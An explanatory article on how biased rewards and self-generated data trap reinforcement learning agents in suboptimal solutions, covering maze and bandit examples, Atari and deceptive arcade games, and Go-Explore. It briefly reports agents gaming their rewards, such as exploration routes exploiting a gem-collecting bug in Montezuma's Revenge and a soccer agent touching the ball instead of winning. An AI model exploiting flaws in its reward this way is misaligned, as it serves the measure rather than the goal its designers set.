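# How biased environments and biased training data trap deep reinforcement learning agents in wrong solutions

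## What it means for a learning agent to be trapped

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated robot or a collection of mathematics problems. After each action it receives a number, called the reward. Over many attempts it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward, without being shown the right actions. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network with many layers holds what the agent has learned. Researchers have used the method to build programs that play Atari games and Go at a superhuman level, and to train language models to solve problems step by step.

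A reinforcement learning agent produces most of its training data by acting, so its early habits affect what it can learn later. Learning from a fixed set of examples does not have this weakness. If an easy behaviour earns a small reward early in training, the agent may settle on it and stop reaching the situations from which it could learn something better. Further training then mostly gives the agent more practice at the easy behaviour.

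### A maze with a coin and a pile of coins

In a simple example, an agent starts at a fork in a small maze. The left passage is a dead end with one coin, two steps away. The right passage leads to a pile of ten coins, eight steps away, past several side turnings where an untrained agent gets lost. Each coin gives a reward of 1. An attempt, or episode, ends when the agent reaches the coin or the pile, or runs out of time.

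The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. The return is the total reward of an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward on the first step, r₂ the reward on the next, and so on. With γ = 0.9, the coin on step two is worth 0.9 and the pile on step eight is worth 10 × 0.9⁷, or about 4.78. The pile is clearly the better target. With γ = 0.5 the order flips: the coin is worth 0.5 and the pile about 0.08. The two are equal at a discount factor of roughly 0.68. As Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, warns, too small a factor makes an agent too greedy, and at zero it pursues only the immediate reward.

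The agent does not know these figures at the start. It builds value estimates, which are predictions of the return from a situation, or from an action in that situation, if the agent then follows its current policy. A greedy policy always takes the action with the highest estimate. Exploration means trying other actions. In the common ε-greedy scheme, the agent acts at random with a small probability ε and greedily the rest of the time. Many agents also keep a replay buffer, a store of past experience from which they draw random batches for training.

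### How the policy chooses its own data

A network trained to recognise animals in labelled photographs learns from a collection that stays the same however badly the network does. An agent that learns while acting gathers its own data as it goes. François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this can be an advantage, since the agent can gather experience where it is most useful. It also creates what *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) calls the problem of coverage, which is that data from the current policy is not guaranteed to be sufficient to improve that policy.

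Some invented numbers for the maze show how coverage can fail. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent updates its policy after each round of 100 episodes. Every episode that begins with a left turn ends at the coin. Of those that begin with a right turn, one in fifty reaches the pile by the direct route, and the rest end with nothing.

| Round | Left turns | Right turns | Episodes that reach the pile | Estimate for left | Estimate for right |
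|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.08 |

In round one the agent has no preference, so it turns left and right equally often. It succeeds only once in fifty right turns and estimates the value of turning right at about 0.10, so the update shifts the policy sharply to the left. In round two it turns right only ten times, too few to expect even one success. By round three it goes left for the coin in 99 of the 100 new episodes. If the replay buffer holds 300 episodes, those from round four replace those from round one, which include the only record of the pile.

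The agent's estimate of 0.10 for the right turn is accurate, because the agent still gets lost after turning right. The turn would be worth 4.78 if the agent knew the way to the pile, but it can learn the way only by going right. It turns right about once per hundred episodes and succeeds once per fifty right turns, so it will reach the pile about once in 5,000 episodes.

Without any exploration, a learner can be trapped permanently. The simplest proof uses a "bandit", a problem in which the learner repeatedly chooses among a few options and has no maze to navigate. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) describes the textbook case, in which each option gives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and the learner starts by trying each once. If the best option happens to give 0 and another gives 1, a purely greedy learner never returns to the best one, because the other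 option's average reward can fall but never reach 0.

Slivkins and colleagues' own theorem covers a much wider class of problems and depends on what they call a decoy. A decoy is an alternative account of the rewards in which an inferior option would be the best, but which is accurate about that option's own reward. For the maze, the decoy is a maze with no pile in it. The coin gives the same reward in both mazes, so a learner could visit it a thousand times without finding out which maze it is in. They proved that where a decoy exists, a greedy learner that starts with one sample of each option has some chance, possibly very small, of choosing the inferior option forever. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) cites proofs that, in simple bandits, the probability of such failures remains substantial even when the learner starts with many samples.

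Practical agents do explore, and a convergence theorem covers some of them. Q-learning, a standard method for learning the value of actions, converges to the correct values under two conditions that François-Lavet and colleagues set out: the agent stores a separate value for every combination of situation and action, and it keeps trying every action in every situation. A deep network violates the first condition, and a training run of ordinary length may fall far short of the second. The theorem also puts no limit on how long convergence takes. So for an agent that explores a little, the useful question is usually how long it will take to escape.

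### What "biased" and "wrong" mean

*Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human Strategies* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Nahavandi, 2018) describes some environments as "profoundly biased" because they draw the agent into a greedy solution. More precisely, a biased environment is one whose rewards or typical situations favour a solution that is worse than the best one, or different from the intended one. The maze is biased because the single coin is so near and so easy to reach, even though the rewards are set correctly, with ten coins worth ten times as much as one.

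A greedy solution is behaviour that collects the easy or early reward and gives up a larger or intended one. It differs from a greedy policy, which always picks the action with the highest estimated value. An agent following a greedy policy has found the best solution if it has mastered the route to the pile and takes it every time.

"Bias" has two other common meanings. In statistics, it is a systematic gap between an estimate and the truth, caused for instance by a false assumption in the model. The estimates in round one of the maze had no such gap, so an agent can go wrong in a biased environment even when its estimates are statistically unbiased. Social bias, such as a lending model treating applicants differently by ethnicity, is a separate subject.

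Behaviour can be wrong because it earns less of the actual reward than other available behaviour would. The usual measure of this shortfall is regret, which *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) defines as the return of the best policy the network can represent minus the return of the current policy. For the agent that always takes the coin, regret is 4.78 − 0.90 = 3.88.

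Behaviour can also earn plenty of reward and still be wrong if it isn't what the designer wanted. In Murphy's example, a soccer-playing agent that receives extra reward for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. A related error comes from a proxy goal, one that calls for the same behaviour as the intended goal in most training situations but not in others.

The distinction affects whether longer training can help. An agent that settles for the coin is missing out on reward, and if it reaches the pile often enough, the same training procedure will teach it to go to the pile. If touching the ball really does earn the soccer agent the most reward, longer training won't correct it and will probably make it better at touching the ball.

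### When an agent counts as trapped

An agent is trapped if it keeps a wrong solution even when the same training procedure continues for a stated, much longer budget. To test this claim, an experimenter must name the procedure, the budget and a better solution that has been shown to exist.

The procedure must stay fixed because changing the exploration rate halfway through is a remedy, and its success is little evidence of what longer training alone would have done. A budget is necessary because no one can observe an agent for ever, and an agent that is trapped after a million steps may be free after ten million. Evidence for the better solution can come from a calculation (as in the maze), a human player, or another agent with the same network but a different training history.

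*Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter, mathematical definition of one kind of trap. This definition too requires that a better policy exist, but the worse policy must also be stable, meaning that a policy that starts close to it drifts back to it. In the paper's smallest example, the agent chooses between two actions, S and E, and its network must fit three features of the input into two dimensions, so some of them overlap. While the agent always chooses S, the best overlap for S gives a return of 0 for S and −0.5 for E. If the agent switched to E and refitted the same network, E would return 0.5.

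This is the same trap as the fork in the maze. The agent stays with S even though the network fits its own data as well as any network of its size could and the agent knows the exact current returns of both actions. It moves to E only if its initial probability of choosing E is above a certain threshold, and otherwise moves to S. Shi and colleagues also show that an agent's return can rise throughout its move to S, if the return is measured with the network refitted at each point. A rising learning curve is therefore weak evidence that an agent is not heading into a trap.

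An experiment in *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026) comes close to applying the practical definition. It took place in a small grid world with a locked door and a reward only for success. The experimenters used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to continue training a policy that had stopped improving. In a comparison condition, they first gave the policy targeted feedback on the task, then continued PPO with the same learning rate and training budget. Additional PPO alone was not enough. Strong feedback moved the policy to a high success rate, which lasted after ordinary training resumed. Intermediate feedback led to moderate success, and results varied across training runs with different random seeds.

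### Conditions that look like a trap

Slow learning is the condition most easily mistaken for being trapped. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on a family of programming puzzles that it had failed to solve even with 128 attempts per puzzle. After a warm-up that gave partial credit, they rewarded only complete solutions. For about 450 training steps, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and an observer who stopped at step 400 would have concluded that it was trapped. Its success rate then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

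When Sun and colleagues skipped the warm-up, training stagnated because no attempt succeeded and their algorithm learns only from differences in reward between attempts. The model lacked a learning signal, but the environment wasn't biased, since no easy reward was reinforcing a wrong solution. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) derives long plateaus followed by a sudden rise in a theoretical model of training on tasks of mixed difficulty. A flat curve is therefore weak evidence that an agent is trapped unless the stated training budget extends well beyond the plateaus that are normal for the task.

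A task can also be too hard for the network. Suppose two junctions in the right passage look identical but require opposite turns. A policy that responds only to the current view cannot reliably make both turns correctly, and neither longer training nor more exploration will help. The definition of regret in Elliott and colleagues is useful here because it compares the agent with the best policy that its own network can represent. If that policy does no better than the agent, the agent needs a different network, perhaps one with memory.

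Finally, the best solution under the reward function may be one the designer doesn't want. With a discount factor of 0.5, the maze agent that takes the coin every time has found the best available policy and has zero regret, even if the designer hoped it would go for the pile. To get a different result, the designer has to change the discount factor or the reward, because better exploration would only confirm that the coin is the better choice.

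These conditions need different remedies, and one cannot tell them apart from a low score. Four questions help to identify the condition in each case. Which was biased, the rewards, the typical situations or the stored data? What solution did the agent settle on, and in what sense was it wrong? Did longer training under the same procedure help, and how much longer did anyone try? What, if anything, got the agent out of that solution?

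## Shooting games that reward attack more than survival

In 2018, Nguyen and colleagues wrote about profoundly biased environments, meaning games in which shooting is rewarded immediately and staying alive is rewarded only later. Researchers already had several ways to stabilize deep reinforcement learning. An agent could learn from random samples of a replay buffer, replay surprising experiences more often, choose actions with one network and evaluate them with another, or pool the experience of many copies playing in parallel. These methods mostly address the similarity between consecutive moments of a game. Nguyen and colleagues argued that all of them may fail when most of the data the agent sees are biased.

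They wrote that training for longer, the obvious response, is undesirable and "may even prove intractable if the observed environment is fully biased". This claim is hard to refute because they did not define "fully biased". If longer training did get an agent out of a wrong solution, one could say that its environment was only partly biased.

### Fuel depots and tanks

In the first example, the agent flies a fighter jet that crashes if it hits an enemy or runs out of fuel. Flying over a fuel depot refills the tank, but shooting the depot earns a high reward. The agent learns to shoot every depot, so it runs out of fuel and rarely reaches the next stage.

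Shooting a depot earns points immediately, so the agent can easily connect the reward with the action. Refuelling gives no reward itself, but it lets the jet keep shooting targets after its tank would otherwise have run dry. To learn this, the agent must fly over depots without shooting them, survive past that point and score there, often enough to raise its value estimate for refuelling. An agent that shoots every depot on sight never gets this experience.

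Nguyen and colleagues ran their experiment on Multiple Tank Defence, a game they built. One or two player tanks guard a base against five enemy tanks. Destroying an enemy earns 10 points, and a new one then appears at a random place on the battlefield. The game ends when the base falls or no player is left. Defending the base earns no points directly and raises the score only by giving players more time to destroy enemies.

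### The experiment with a goal map

The baseline was A3C, in which several copies of an agent play separate copies of the game and jointly update one network. Nguyen and colleagues trained A3C with and without a "goal map" for 10 million steps each in the two-player game. At 20 checkpoints, they ran the current policy for 50,000 steps and recorded the average episode reward and length. For comparison, 50,000 steps of human play set the novice level, and up to 500,000 steps set the competent level.

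A goal map records what a person thinks each tank should aim at. In the paper's example, one tank targets all the enemies inside a marked region, and the other targets the enemy closest to the base. Software turns the map into a black image with a white square for each target. Each tank has its own network, which receives this image alongside the game screen. A person can later redirect a trained tank by moving the squares, without retraining it.

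A3C with the goal map performed "200% better" than plain A3C and passed the competent human level. That could mean two or three times the score, and the paper shows the baseline's scores only as curves on a graph. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the gap to the plain agents chasing enemies instead of protecting the base.

They give exact scores for three further variants, all of which use the goal map. The last column here divides reward by steps.

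| Variant | Mean reward per episode | Mean steps per episode | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tank, with a person changing its targets during play | 149 | 152 | 0.98 |
| One trained tank and one human player | 301 | 234 | 1.29 |
| Two tanks, each shooting only on its own side | 363 | 295 | 1.23 |

The two tanks with separate sides scored slightly more slowly than the tank with a human partner, but scored 21% more overall because their episodes lasted 26% longer. This is some evidence that surviving longer raises the score in this game, though the two variants also differ in who was playing.

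The claim about training time was never tested. That would have required training plain A3C well beyond 10 million steps, and no run went further than that. The baseline took two days on an eight-core processor, so a run ten times as long would have taken about 20 days, which is inconvenient but hardly intractable.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The paper reports no random seeds, so the difference could partly reflect one lucky or unlucky run. It includes no agent with stronger exploration, such as one that earns a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Only the goal-map agents benefited from human knowledge, since they could see which targets mattered and the system used reward information attached to the map to train them. They also took three days to train instead of two. An agent with this much help would probably beat plain A3C in an unbiased game too. The result shows that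 human guidance worked, but not that it was necessary.

### When attacking is the correct answer

A different explanation for the plain agents' behaviour is that they were solving the problem they had been set. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker averages 2 points a step and loses the base at step 60, while a defender averages 1 point a step and lasts 300 steps. For a steady reward r over T steps, with a discount factor γ below 1,

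return = r × (1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ)

| Discount factor | Attacker's return | Defender's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 120 | 300 |
| 0.9999 | 120 | 296 |
| 0.99 | 91 | 95 |
| 0.98 | 70 | 50 |

Defending the base is the better strategy only when the discount factor is above about 0.989. Below that, attacking is correct, just as taking the single coin was correct in the maze with a discount factor of 0.5, so an agent that learns to defend the base has made a mistake.

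With a discount factor of 0.99, the defender is only 5% ahead, and an agent learning from noisy episodes could take a long time to detect that gap. If each behaviour's return had a standard deviation of 30 points across episodes, the agent would need roughly 350 episodes of each before the gap reached two standard errors. Without discounting, the gap is 180 points, and a few episodes would be enough.

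This matters for Multiple Tank Defence because Nguyen and colleagues judged their agents by total undiscounted reward per episode, while A3C normally trains on discounted returns. An agent can earn a high discounted return but a low total reward. The paper does not give a discount factor, and states only that the network parameters follow the original A3C work apart from a few listed changes. Retraining plain A3C with a higher discount factor would have been an easy way to check whether short-sightedness explained the result.

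### River Raid as a test of the claim

River Raid, which Activision released for the Atari 2600 console in 1982, closely matches the fuel-depot example. Unlike games that researchers have built to mislead learning agents, it was made for people, and many agents have played it as part of a standard set of Atari games. *JAXtari* (2026), a modifiable version of that set, describes the rules. Fuel runs down continuously, and the player loses a jet when the tank is empty. The player starts with three jets in reserve and gains another for every 10,000 points.

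Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) pointed to the same problem in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* They wrote that general-purpose agents do not recognise the fuel containers as a potential bonus "and so die quickly", and that this would remain an open challenge even with smart exploration. They offered this as an intuition about why agents fall short of the best human players, and did not measure how often jets ran out of fuel.

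DQN was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to play a wide range of Atari games with a single set of settings, and its best-known results date from 2015. *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021) reprints DQN's scores beside those of a faster implementation of the same algorithm. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) compares DQN with several early improvements, and *Agent57* (2020) covers much stronger agents.

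| Player | River Raid score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 1,339 | *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* |
| DQN (2015) | about 8,300 | *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* |
| DQN, faster implementation | 13,405 | *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* |
| Human tester | 13,513 | *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* |
| Double DQN | 14,885 | *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* |
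| Rainbow-IQN | 15,656 | Toromanoff and colleagues |
| Human baseline in later papers | 17,118 | *Agent57* |
| Dueling network | 21,163 | *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* |
| Agent57 | 63,319 | *Agent57* |
| MuZero | 323,417 | *Agent57* |
| Human world record | 1,000,000 | Toromanoff and colleagues |

(The source prints the 2015 DQN score as 8,136, but the percentage beside it implies 8,316.)

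The 2015 agent closed 57% of the gap between random play and the human tester, roughly what you would expect if it were stuck on a greedy solution. But the faster implementation of the same algorithm closed 99% of the gap, so DQN does not always score low in this environment. Double DQN, which uses separate networks to choose and evaluate actions, scored about twice the 7,378 points of the DQN agent in the same comparison. An agent that replayed surprising experience more often also scored about twice as much, with 14,522. Nguyen and colleagues thought both techniques might fail in a biased environment, but three years earlier both had brought large gains in a game that matches their own example.

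The scores are not all comparable because the researchers ran their tests differently. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), agents began from positions taken from human play, and DQN scored 4,065 against a human score of 14,382, which is 25% of the way from random play to the human score. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, but the gap between 8,300 and 323,417 is too large to be due to test conditions.

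#### Whether more training helped

Toromanoff and colleagues provide the best evidence on longer training, because they followed one agent under a fixed procedure. Rainbow-IQN, which combines several improvements to DQN, scored 3,956 after 10 million frames of play, 15,069 after 50 million, 15,891 after 100 million and 15,656 after 200 million. Anyone who had stopped at 10 million frames would have missed three quarters of the final score. (The 10 million steps in the tank experiment may correspond to as many as 50 million frames, since those agents repeated each action five times, and learning speeds differ between games.)

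After 50 million frames, though, four times as much training raised the score by only 4%. This comes fairly close to the definition of a trapped agent, since human players have done far better. But it is a single run on this game, and a flat score cannot show that fuel was the reason.

Later agents scored much higher without a goal map, partly because extra jets make scores grow faster than skill. Rainbow-IQN's score of 15,656 works out at about 3,100 points for each of five jets, and Agent57's at about 6,300 points per jet. MuZero, which plans ahead using a learned model of the game, would have earned 32 extra jets on the way to 323,417. If it lost all 36 jets by the end, it averaged about 9,000 points per jet. So MuZero scored about 20 times as much as Rainbow-IQN with only about three times as many points per jet, or somewhat more if it still had jets left.

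These agents used a different training procedure as well as training for longer, so they don't show that longer training alone would have been enough. *Agent57* describes an agent that chooses among 32 combinations of discount factor and exploration bonus, with discount factors between 0.99 and 0.9999. An Atari agent typically makes 15 decisions a second, so a reward half a minute away keeps about 1% of its value at 0.99 and about 96% at 0.9999. That could make a large difference to whether saving a fuel depot looks worthwhile. Agent57 also learned from 256 copies playing in parallel, each taking about 260 steps a second. At that rate it would gather 200 million steps in under an hour. The published scores cannot separate the effects of the longer horizon, the added exploration and the extra experience.

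#### Whether agents still shoot the depots

Agents with high scores may still shoot depots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested five types of agent that had trained for 200 million frames on the ordinary game, where they scored between 11,251 and 17,421. In a variant that deducts 80 points for shooting a depot, the same agents scored between 4,763 and 7,972. This change would not have lowered the score of an agent that never shot depots, so these agents probably shot them routinely. Some of the drop may be indirect, if the lower scores also meant that the agents missed the extra jet awarded at 10,000 points.

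Another variant allowed shooting only at unavoidable obstacles. The agents' scores fell to between 757 and 1,656, while human players in a parallel study improved. Much of the agents' fall may reflect a general inability to cope with anything unfamiliar, because changing only the colours cut their scores even further, to between 234 and 721. The fall therefore doesn't establish that the agents had learned to attack but not to survive.

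Shooting depots is sometimes the right move. Nguyen and colleagues wanted an agent that shoots them for points and refuels when the tank is low. Toromanoff and colleagues explain that the usual training setup for Atari agents clips every reward to between −1 and 1. A depot then counts for no more than any other target, so its high point value cannot be what attracts these agents.

On this evidence, some agents were stuck at a mediocre score in River Raid for a long time, including one that barely improved over its last 150 million frames. Agents with different algorithms and more experience did not get stuck there, and none of the later agents in the table needed a person to mark the targets. It is still a guess that fuel caused the plateau. An experimenter could test this by counting how many jets an agent loses to an empty tank at each stage of training and checking whether that number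 falls as the score rises.

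## Games built to lead a learner the wrong way

It is hard to tell which of River Raid's rewards, if any, mislead an agent. Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues (2018), in *Deceptive Games*, avoided this problem by building small arcade games, each designed to mislead agents in a known way. They call a game deceptive if its rewards or other parts of its design lead an agent away from the best policy. The games give agents complete and accurate information. An agent that could examine every possible sequence of actions would always play them well, but real agents have to take shortcuts, and each game targets one of those shortcuts.

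The "greed trap" targets players that judge actions by their near-term effects. It uses a small early reward to draw them into an action that puts a larger, later reward out of reach. The "generality trap" targets players that learn one rule about an object and apply it everywhere. The rule works until the player meets a critical exception.

Anderson and colleagues first tried the games on 36 planning programs, which use a copy of the game's rules to look ahead before each move and do not train. Each program played each level ten times, and none solved every game. In one game, 235 of the 360 attempts reached the best possible score of nine points. When the designers added an exit that won the game at once, only 48 attempts reached that score.

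### Four games and one learning agent

A year later, in *"Superstition" in the Network*, Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) ran the first test of a deep reinforcement learning agent on these games. They used A2C, a close relative of A3C, the baseline in the tank game. On each of four games, they trained five agents from different random seeds, using the default settings and the screen image as input. They then compared average scores over about 150 games with those of six planning programs, which had 40 milliseconds to choose each move.

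| Game | A2C | Best planning program | A2C's rank among the seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeceptiCoins, level 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | joint 1st |
| DeceptiCoins, level 2 | 3.79 | 4.0 | 2nd |
| DeceptiCoins, level 3 | 2.0 | 4.0 | joint 2nd |
| Invest | 69.6 | 190.1 | 2nd |
| Flower | 228.9 | 605.0 | 6th |
| WaferThinMints | −6.2 | 8.75 | 7th |

The best program differs from game to game, so A2C looks worse in the middle columns than it does against any other single program. In Invest, A2C beat five of the six other programs.

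DeceptiCoins is a greed trap much like the fork in the maze. One path offers gold coins immediately, and the other has more coins further away. The agent can't go back once it has taken a path. The choice is the same on all three levels, but the levels get larger. A2C learned the better path on the first level and usually took it on the second, though learning took several times longer. On the third, it ended up taking the nearby coins.

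That failure more likely happens because an untrained agent starts right beside the easy path and seldom reaches the end of the long one than because of discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, the usual default for A2C, a reward loses half its value over 69 steps. The richer path was worth twice as much, so its coins would have to be about 69 steps further away before the nearby coins became the correct choice. Bontrager and colleagues describe all the levels as relatively small, so discounting probably doesn't explain the failure.

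WaferThinMints is a generality trap. Each mint is worth a point, but a player who eats the tenth dies and loses 20 points. A waiter keeps putting down new mints at random and can box the player in. The best strategy is to avoid mints early on, then eat up to nine near the end. A2C learned to rush to the room where the first mints lie, eat them, and stay there avoiding the rest until it was trapped. A fatal game scores no lower than −11, so A2C's average score of −6.2 means it ate the tenth mint in more than half of its games.

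### Getting worse by getting faster

In Flower, seeds are worth nothing at first and grow into flowers worth up to 10 points. After the agent collects one, another starts growing in the same place. The best strategy is to collect each flower when it is fully grown.

A2C's score rose while the agent was learning where the flowers were, then dropped suddenly. By then, the agent had found a circuit through all the flowers and was completing it too quickly for them to grow.

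Speed can lower an agent's score. Suppose a flower is worth nothing for its first 10 steps, 1 point from step 10, 4 points from step 20 and 10 points from step 30.

| Steps per circuit | Points per visit to a flower | Points per 100 steps, per flower |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 25 |
| 30 | 10 | 33 |
| 25 | 4 | 16 |
| 20 | 4 | 20 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |

Speeding up from 40 steps to 30 helps, but speeding up further to 25 cuts the score in half. An agent that has reached 20 steps is then in a local optimum. If it slows down slightly, to 25, it earns less, and it benefits only if it slows all the way to 30. (If flowers gained value at a constant rate, a faster circuit would do no harm.)

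The agent probably speeds past the best point because its value estimates come from slower circuits, on which the next flower was always ripe, so hurrying seems to bring the same reward sooner. The estimates fall only after the agent has sped up, and A2C has no replay buffer to store what slower play earned. Bontrager and colleagues give a similar explanation. The network was capable of a better policy, because it had one earlier in training, before its reward dropped.

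Reward clipping might also explain the agent's hurry. Bontrager and colleagues used the standard training setup for Atari games, which clips rewards, but they do not say whether they kept the clipping. If they did, a 10-point flower counted for no more than a 1-point one, and the agent was right to hurry. Its behaviour in Invest is some evidence against this explanation.

### Running to the corner

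In Invest, the agent collects a few coins and can then hand points to three bankers. A banker takes the points, disappears, and later pays back more. The best strategy is to invest with all three as often as possible. The last column below gives each trade's value at the moment of investing, with a discount factor of 0.99.

| Banker | Cost | Payout | Delay in steps | Gain | Discounted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
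| Green | 3 | 5 | 30 | 2 | 0.70 |
| Red | 7 | 15 | 60 | 8 | 1.21 |
| Blue | 5 | 10 | 90 | 5 | −0.95 |

Untrained agents scored fairly well because they bumped into all three bankers by accident. Training then made them worse, because they learned to avoid the immediate loss of points and stopped investing, first with Blue, then with Red and finally with Green. A2C updates its network every five steps, so the loss affects learning almost at once, while even Green's payout arrives six updates later. The agents eventually went back to Green, but not to Blue or Red. If the discount factor was 0.99, they were right to avoid Blue but wrong to avoid Red.

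With clipped rewards, every investment would subtract 1 point and return 1 point later, which is a loss at any discount factor below 1. But all five agents kept investing with Green, so the rewards were probably not clipped.

After each investment, the agents ran to a far corner on the right and waited. When the Green Banker returned, they ran back, invested again and repeated the trip. Some always chose the top corner and others the bottom. The run took about as long as the payout. An agent standing next to the banker could have reinvested immediately and made roughly twice as many trades.

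Bontrager and colleagues call this superstition, after a 1948 experiment by the psychologist B. F. Skinner. A machine fed pigeons at regular intervals regardless of what they did, and the birds developed elaborate rituals, as if these brought the food. Similarly, an agent may have wandered off after investing and happened to be in the corner when the payout came. From then on it repeated the whole sequence. The agent had to invest to get the payout, but nothing pushed it to stop running to the corner.

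The run may also have helped the agent keep time. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) trained agents to watch an interval of up to 1.7 seconds and then wait equally long. Agents without memory learned to do this, though less accurately than agents with memory. The agents without memory moved their gaze along a fixed path, and their position on it showed how much time had passed. Rats trained to time an interval also develop fixed sequences of movements.

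The corner run could be a clock of this kind. A missing banker looks the same after 5 steps as after 25, but the agent's distance from the corner changes as it runs. Bontrager and colleagues suggest that the agent used movement to predict the payout. Adding a timer to the screen could test this. If the run served as a clock, agents trained with the timer should be less likely to develop it.

### Whether longer training would have helped

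In pilot runs of 20 million frames, the agents normally settled within 2 million, so Bontrager and colleagues cut the main runs to 5 million. If the pilot agents settled on the same wrong solutions, they kept them for about 18 million more frames, which would make them trapped on a budget of 20 million. But the paper does not report the pilot scores or how many seeds the pilots used, so this evidence is weaker than a full learning curve. WaferThinMints is an exception, because its agents had not settled by 5 million frames and might have improved with more training.

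The 2019 results come from a single algorithm, A2C, which explores weakly. It explores only through the randomness in its own policy, which usually shrinks as the policy improves. Bontrager and colleagues accepted that newer methods might solve the games, but did not test any.

### How Go-Explore works

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) targeted exploration directly with *Go-Explore*, one of the newer methods. They argued that agents explore badly for two reasons, even when they receive a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations.

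The first problem, "detachment", occurs when an agent explores half of one area, drifts into another, and by then has used up the bonuses that would have led it back. The second, "derailment", occurs when an agent is heading back to a promising place and the random actions it takes to explore throw it off course. If each of 100 precise steps has a 5% chance of going wrong, the agent arrives only 0.6% of the time.

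Go-Explore keeps an archive of places it has reached. It shrinks each screen image to 11 × 8 pixels in a few shades of grey, and treats all screens that then look the same as one "cell". It repeats four steps:

1. Choose a cell from the archive, favouring those that it has seldom visited or that recently led to new ones. Every cell keeps some chance of selection.
2. Return to that cell without any random actions. The simplest way is to restore a saved state of the game.
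3. Explore from there with up to 100 random actions, usually repeating the previous one so that the player moves in a consistent direction.
4. Add every new cell to the archive, along with the route, the saved state and the score. If the cell is already there, keep the route with the higher score, or the shorter one if the scores are equal.

The result is a fixed list of actions, which fails as soon as the game behaves slightly differently, so a second phase trains a neural network. The network starts near the end of a good route and practises until it matches the route's score from there. The starting point then moves gradually back along the route until the network can play the whole game.

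On the third level of DeceptiCoins, this procedure should keep advancing along the richer path however many easy coins it has found, because the archive keeps each new cell on that path. In Invest, handing points to a banker lowers the score, but the banker also disappears from the screen. If that change is still visible in the shrunken image, the archive gains a new cell despite the lower score.

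Ecoffet and colleagues tested Go-Explore on Atari games instead. One of them, Pitfall, is deceptive in a similar way because it has only 32 treasures across 255 rooms, and many actions lose a few points. Standard agents learn to stand still or move around near the start. They scored zero or less even after up to 22 billion frames, which is much stronger evidence than the A2C pilot runs that longer training can fail.

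Go-Explore averaged 59,494 points on Pitfall when its cells recorded the player's room and position. In *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020), an improved version reached 102,571, close to the maximum of 112,000. The improved version scored 6,954 when its cells recorded only shrunken images, slightly above the human average of 6,463.

Restoring saved states started a debate about whether the comparison was fair, since the other agents had to play from the beginning each time. A robot learning in the real world also can't restore a saved state. In response, the 2020 paper introduces a version that trains a policy to travel back to each cell. That version still scored 20,093 on Pitfall, with cells defined by room and position. Later variants for language models keep the archive and change the other steps. *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration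 Problems* (2025) describes some in which a language model chooses which state to return to and how to act from there.

Agents that explore well also find rewards nobody intended. In another game, Montezuma's Revenge, 57 of 100 runs completed the first level. In 51 of those, the highest-scoring route exploited a bug that lets the player collect gems indefinitely. Ecoffet and colleagues had to filter out these routes with hand-written rules before training the network.

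### Misleading rewards in 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments isolate the effect of exploration more cleanly. In *Reward Inflation*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a Q-learning agent without a neural network on a slippery 8 × 8 grid with holes, a nearby goal worth 0.25 and a distant goal worth 1. When the share of random actions fell from 100% to 1% over the first million steps, 6 of 32 runs ended with a policy that favoured the nearby goal. When it fell over the full 2 million steps of each run, none of 32 did, though with so few runs the true rate could still be as high as about 9%. Training time was the same in both conditions, so it cannot explain the difference.

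Lee and colleagues mainly studied a technique that gradually scales up rewards during training, which gives recent experience more weight. When rewards grew by 50% every 100,000 steps, 94% of runs ended up favouring the nearby goal. Reducing exploration more slowly lowered that share only to 59%. These results fit the coverage problem, since an agent that already prefers the nearby goal fills its recent experience with visits to it.

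In 2018, Anderson and colleagues suggested that someone could trap curious agents by building a game that punishes exploration. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) describes an experiment much like this. Agents had to find an invisible path across a grid, and any step off the path sent them back to the start. When only success was rewarded, five types of network with memory succeeded in 14% to 20% of attempts. The experimenters then added a penalty of 1/128 of a point for each step off the path. This didn't change the best policy, because an agent that knows the path never steps off it, but every network's success rate fell to zero in all ten seeds.

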